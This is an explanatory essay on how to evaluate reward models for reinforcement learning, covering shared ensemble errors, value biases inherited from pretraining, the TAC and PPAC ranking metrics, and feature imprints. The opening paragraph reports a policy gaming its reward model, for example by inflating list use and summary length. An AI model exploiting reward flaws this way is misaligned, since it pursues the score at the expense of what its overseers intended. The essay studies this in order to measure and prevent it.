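Reinforcement learning exposed errors that all the reward models shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Averaging the models' rewards did not prevent any of these changes.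 Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles are good at showing uncertainty when the choice between two answers is close, but far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Agreement between reward models can be misleading when they share errors. Suppose five reward models each rank 80% of pairs correctly. If their errors are independent, a unanimous ranking is wrong about once in 1,000 times. Now suppose a shared flaw makes all five wrong on the same 10% of pairs, and their errors on the other pairs are independent. Each model is still 80% accurate, but a unanimous ranking is wrong one time in six. Adding more models with the same flaw cannot raise the accuracy of a majority vote above 90%.

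Reward models can share errors because they were built from the same language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, by having them score every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring words showed systematic differences in values between the two families. The researchers traced these differences to the probabilities the language models gave to words before reward training. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models from different base models, using the same source and amount of preference data.

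The link between probabilities and rewards follows from the closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The difference between two language models' log probabilities can serve as an implicit reward, and the study found the same biases in it. If most of the reward models in a comparison started from Llama, the largest cluster might only reflect that shared base, so agreement among five reward models with the same base is closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

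Language models used as judges can agree for similar reasons. Gehrmann asked several of them whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. But a dedicated model trained on human judgements predicted the human verdicts better than either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 did.

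### Rankings of trajectories

People who can't write down a reward function can often say which of two courses of events they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings to calculate the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC). For each pair of trajectories that a person has compared, they check which has the higher return under the reward function. The score is

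TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way and Q the number they rank oppositely. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. The result runs from −1 to 1. This is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings.

A ranking can also include gambles over trajectories. In the paper's example, a person ranks a safe car trip first, staying parked second, a trip with a 10% chance of crashing third, and a certain crash last. The second reward function in this table is a variant added to the paper's example.

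| Outcome | Person's rank | Return if a crash is −50 | Return if a crash is −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Staying parked | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trip with a 10% chance of crashing | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Certain crash | 4 | −50 | −100 |
| TAC | | 0.67 | 1 |

The first reward function ranks five of the six pairs correctly but places the risky trip above staying parked, so its TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With a crash at −100, every pair is in the right order and the TAC is 1, but any crash reward below −90 would give the same score. A crash reward of −91 would favour a trip with a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing over staying parked, while −1,000,000 would favour staying parked. To distinguish them, someone would have to ask about that smaller risk.

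Without ties, TAC equals 2a − 1, where a is the ranking accuracy, so it also ignores the size of a mistake. A reward function that gives 12 for staying parked and is otherwise the same as the first also gets one pair wrong and scores 0.67. A car maximizing the first function would still drive if it crashed on every tenth trip, while a car maximizing the second would never leave. TAC improves on ordinary accuracy mainly when people compare gambles, because their choices reveal how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

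Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant never changes its TAC. In tasks that never end, potential shaping is also guaranteed to leave TAC unchanged if and only if the two items in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. With such pairs, TAC avoids the failure of episode-return correlation.

The score depends on which trajectories are chosen, as it does with any coverage distribution. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories with clearly different behaviours, such as those of agents partly trained on different reward functions. In a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, where an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

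They also asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for this grid world. Participants chose the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw each one's TAC. Their reported mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows that TAC helps people when the ranking is correct, but doesn't show that experts can provide a correct ranking.

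A second study used human judgements. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Participants saw 15 of the 148 pairs of video clips that one of the researchers had labelled. All participants could see the two returns for each pair, and six also saw the TAC. Policies trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the target 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

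Even with TAC, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of TAC. In Lunar Lander, policies trained on these rewards succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for rewards learned with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but the difference was not statistically significant. Policies trained on the task's default reward succeeded every time. A developer who trains a reward model this way needs new rankings to test it, because a high TAC on the training pairs shows only that the training worked.

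### Automatically ranked policies

A person can rank only a limited number of behaviours, and a short ranking may not distinguish a good reward from a fairly good one. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) generates a longer ranking from pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories. Its Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert who is optimal under the true reward, and that all the rejected ones come from a single worse policy.

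The calculation first estimates Q(s, a), the expert's expected return after taking action a in state s, and trains a policy π to imitate the rejected behaviour. It then moves π towards the expert in steps:

new π(a|s) is proportional to π(a|s) · e^(Q(s, a)/α),

where a larger α means a smaller step. This should give a chain of steadily better policies. The researchers run policies from the chain, rank them by average return under the reward function being tested, and compare this ranking with the order of the chain. PPAC is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, averaged over starting states. With five policies, swapping the best two gives 0.9 and swapping the best and worst gives −0.6.

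Wang and colleagues tested PPAC in DoorKey, a grid world where an agent needs a key to reach its goal, and in HalfCheetah. They built five rewards. One was a shaped copy of the true reward, which should score the same as the true reward, and they expected the others to be progressively worse.

| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
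| True reward with shaping | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC separated the rewards much better than TAC, but the test put TAC at a disadvantage. Each pair contained one trajectory from a fully trained policy and one from a half-trained policy, which any reasonable reward would rank correctly. More varied trajectories might have exposed the unwanted bonuses. The results show that PPAC ranks the rewards in the order the researchers intended, but it would be stronger evidence if PPAC predicted how well policies trained on each reward would perform.

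STARC did poorly in the same tests because its estimates put the shaped reward far from the true one. Wang and colleagues say this contradicts STARC's theoretical invariance. But the exact distance between the two rewards is zero, so estimation error is a more likely explanation, as in the earlier Reacher test.

Wang and colleagues state that each policy in the PPAC chain is better than the one before it if Q is exact, but a small example suggests that this guarantee needs a further condition. Suppose a driver can take a long road worth 0.5, or a cliff road worth 1 if she drives carefully and −1 if she doesn't. The expert takes the cliff road and drives carefully. A novice takes the cliff road 10% of the time and drives it carefully only 5% of the time, so her expected value is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. One step with α = 10 raises the two probabilities to 10.5% and 6%. Her value falls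 slightly, to 0.356, because she takes the cliff road more often but still usually drives it carelessly. PPAC would then penalise the true reward for ranking the two policies correctly. A much larger step avoids the problem in this example.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of Q is another weak point, especially because optimal demonstrations contain little information about the other actions. They also caution that a high PPAC is evidence only about situations the supplied trajectories cover.

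### What a reward model responds to

Developers can also ask which features of an answer raise its score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a reward model trained on, among other data, 160,800 pairs of conversations that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were features that the reward model might have learned by accident. The researchers then fitted the equation

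r(t) = cᵢ + Σ β_f · f(t) + error,

where t is one of the two conversations in pair i, and f(t) is 1 if the conversation has feature f and 0 otherwise. The constant cᵢ absorbs whatever the two conversations share, including any reward that depends only on the prompt. The coefficient β_f, called the feature imprint, is the average difference in reward associated with a feature when the other features stay the same.

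The reward model had a harmlessness imprint of 2.09, on a scale where rewards ran from −8.5 to 6.2. An earlier version that had not been trained on these comparisons had a harmlessness imprint of −0.85. The eloquence imprint fell from 1.40 in the earlier version to 0.81. Training therefore moved the reward model towards the intended values but did not remove its preference for eloquence.

To test more directly whether tone itself affects the score, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell by three percentage points, to 71%. When a rewrite made the preferred conversation less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a new mistake rose by about 12% or 13%. This is better evidence of tone's effect than the regression, which can attribute to one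 feature the effects of others that often accompany it.

The main limitation of feature imprints is that someone has to choose the features in advance. Eisenstein and colleagues might have foreseen the problem with their assistant from a feature imprint for lists, but only if they had thought to include lists. Scoring every token in the vocabulary avoids this choice but covers only one-word responses. Imprints also describe ordinary answers, so they may not hold for the unusual ones that optimisation produces. The feature labels come from a language model, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when they used a different model.

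### When people disagree or judge wrongly

Revel and colleagues also found that the reward model preferred the conversation people had rejected in 26% of pairs. In 18% of pairs, it disagreed with the human label both before and after training on the comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label in only 34% of these cases where it preferred one conversation, compared with 86% of the cases where the reward model had agreed with the label both times. Either many of the human labels were wrong, or the two models had the same bias. A metric that treats the labels as the truth cannot distinguish these possibilities.

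One position is that a true reward exists and disagreements between labellers are noise. The 2026 study of TAC proves that, under a limiting form of its training loss, noisy labels give the same best reward as clean ones if fewer than half the labels for each kind of pair are wrong. On this view, a metric should allow for the noise. If 60% of labellers prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, no reward function can agree with more than 60% of the labels, so the highest possible TAC is 0.2, which should count as a perfect score. But if the 40% simply want longer answers, this treats their preference as an error.

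Another position is that people have a true preference but sometimes misjudge it in the same direction, for example by trusting confident prose. If so, more labels of the same kind would not correct the error. Muslimani and colleagues warn that TAC could mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what people really believe. A metric then needs a better reference, such as judgements from people who have had time to check the facts. Someone must still decide which judgements to correct, and agreement among language models is not enough to justify a correction.

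A third option is to combine people's preferences into one reward, but a majority vote may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. A reward without ties can match at most two, which gives a TAC of 0.33. Averaging numerical rewards avoids the cycle but requires a common scale for different people's preferences, which comparisons alone don't provide.

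The remaining position is that there are several true rewards. Gehrmann argues for one version of it, in which reward models belong to particular organisations. In a simple case from the 2026 study of TAC, researchers deliberately learned separate rewards for aggressive and timid driving in a racing game. For two other tasks, they trained a separate reward model for each of six or seven annotators. They left the problem of reconciling several experts to future work.

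If there are several true rewards, a metric should give a distance from each. If two groups' rewards are D apart, the triangle inequality implies that no reward can be closer than D/2 to both. Suppose the two rewards are uncorrelated, so their EPIC distance is 0.71. An equal mixture of their standard versions is 0.38 from each. A reward identical to the first group's is 0 from that group's reward and 0.71 from the second group's, an average of 0.35. Choosing the lowest average distance would therefore favour serving one group and ignoring the other, while choosing the lowest maximum distance would favour the mixture.
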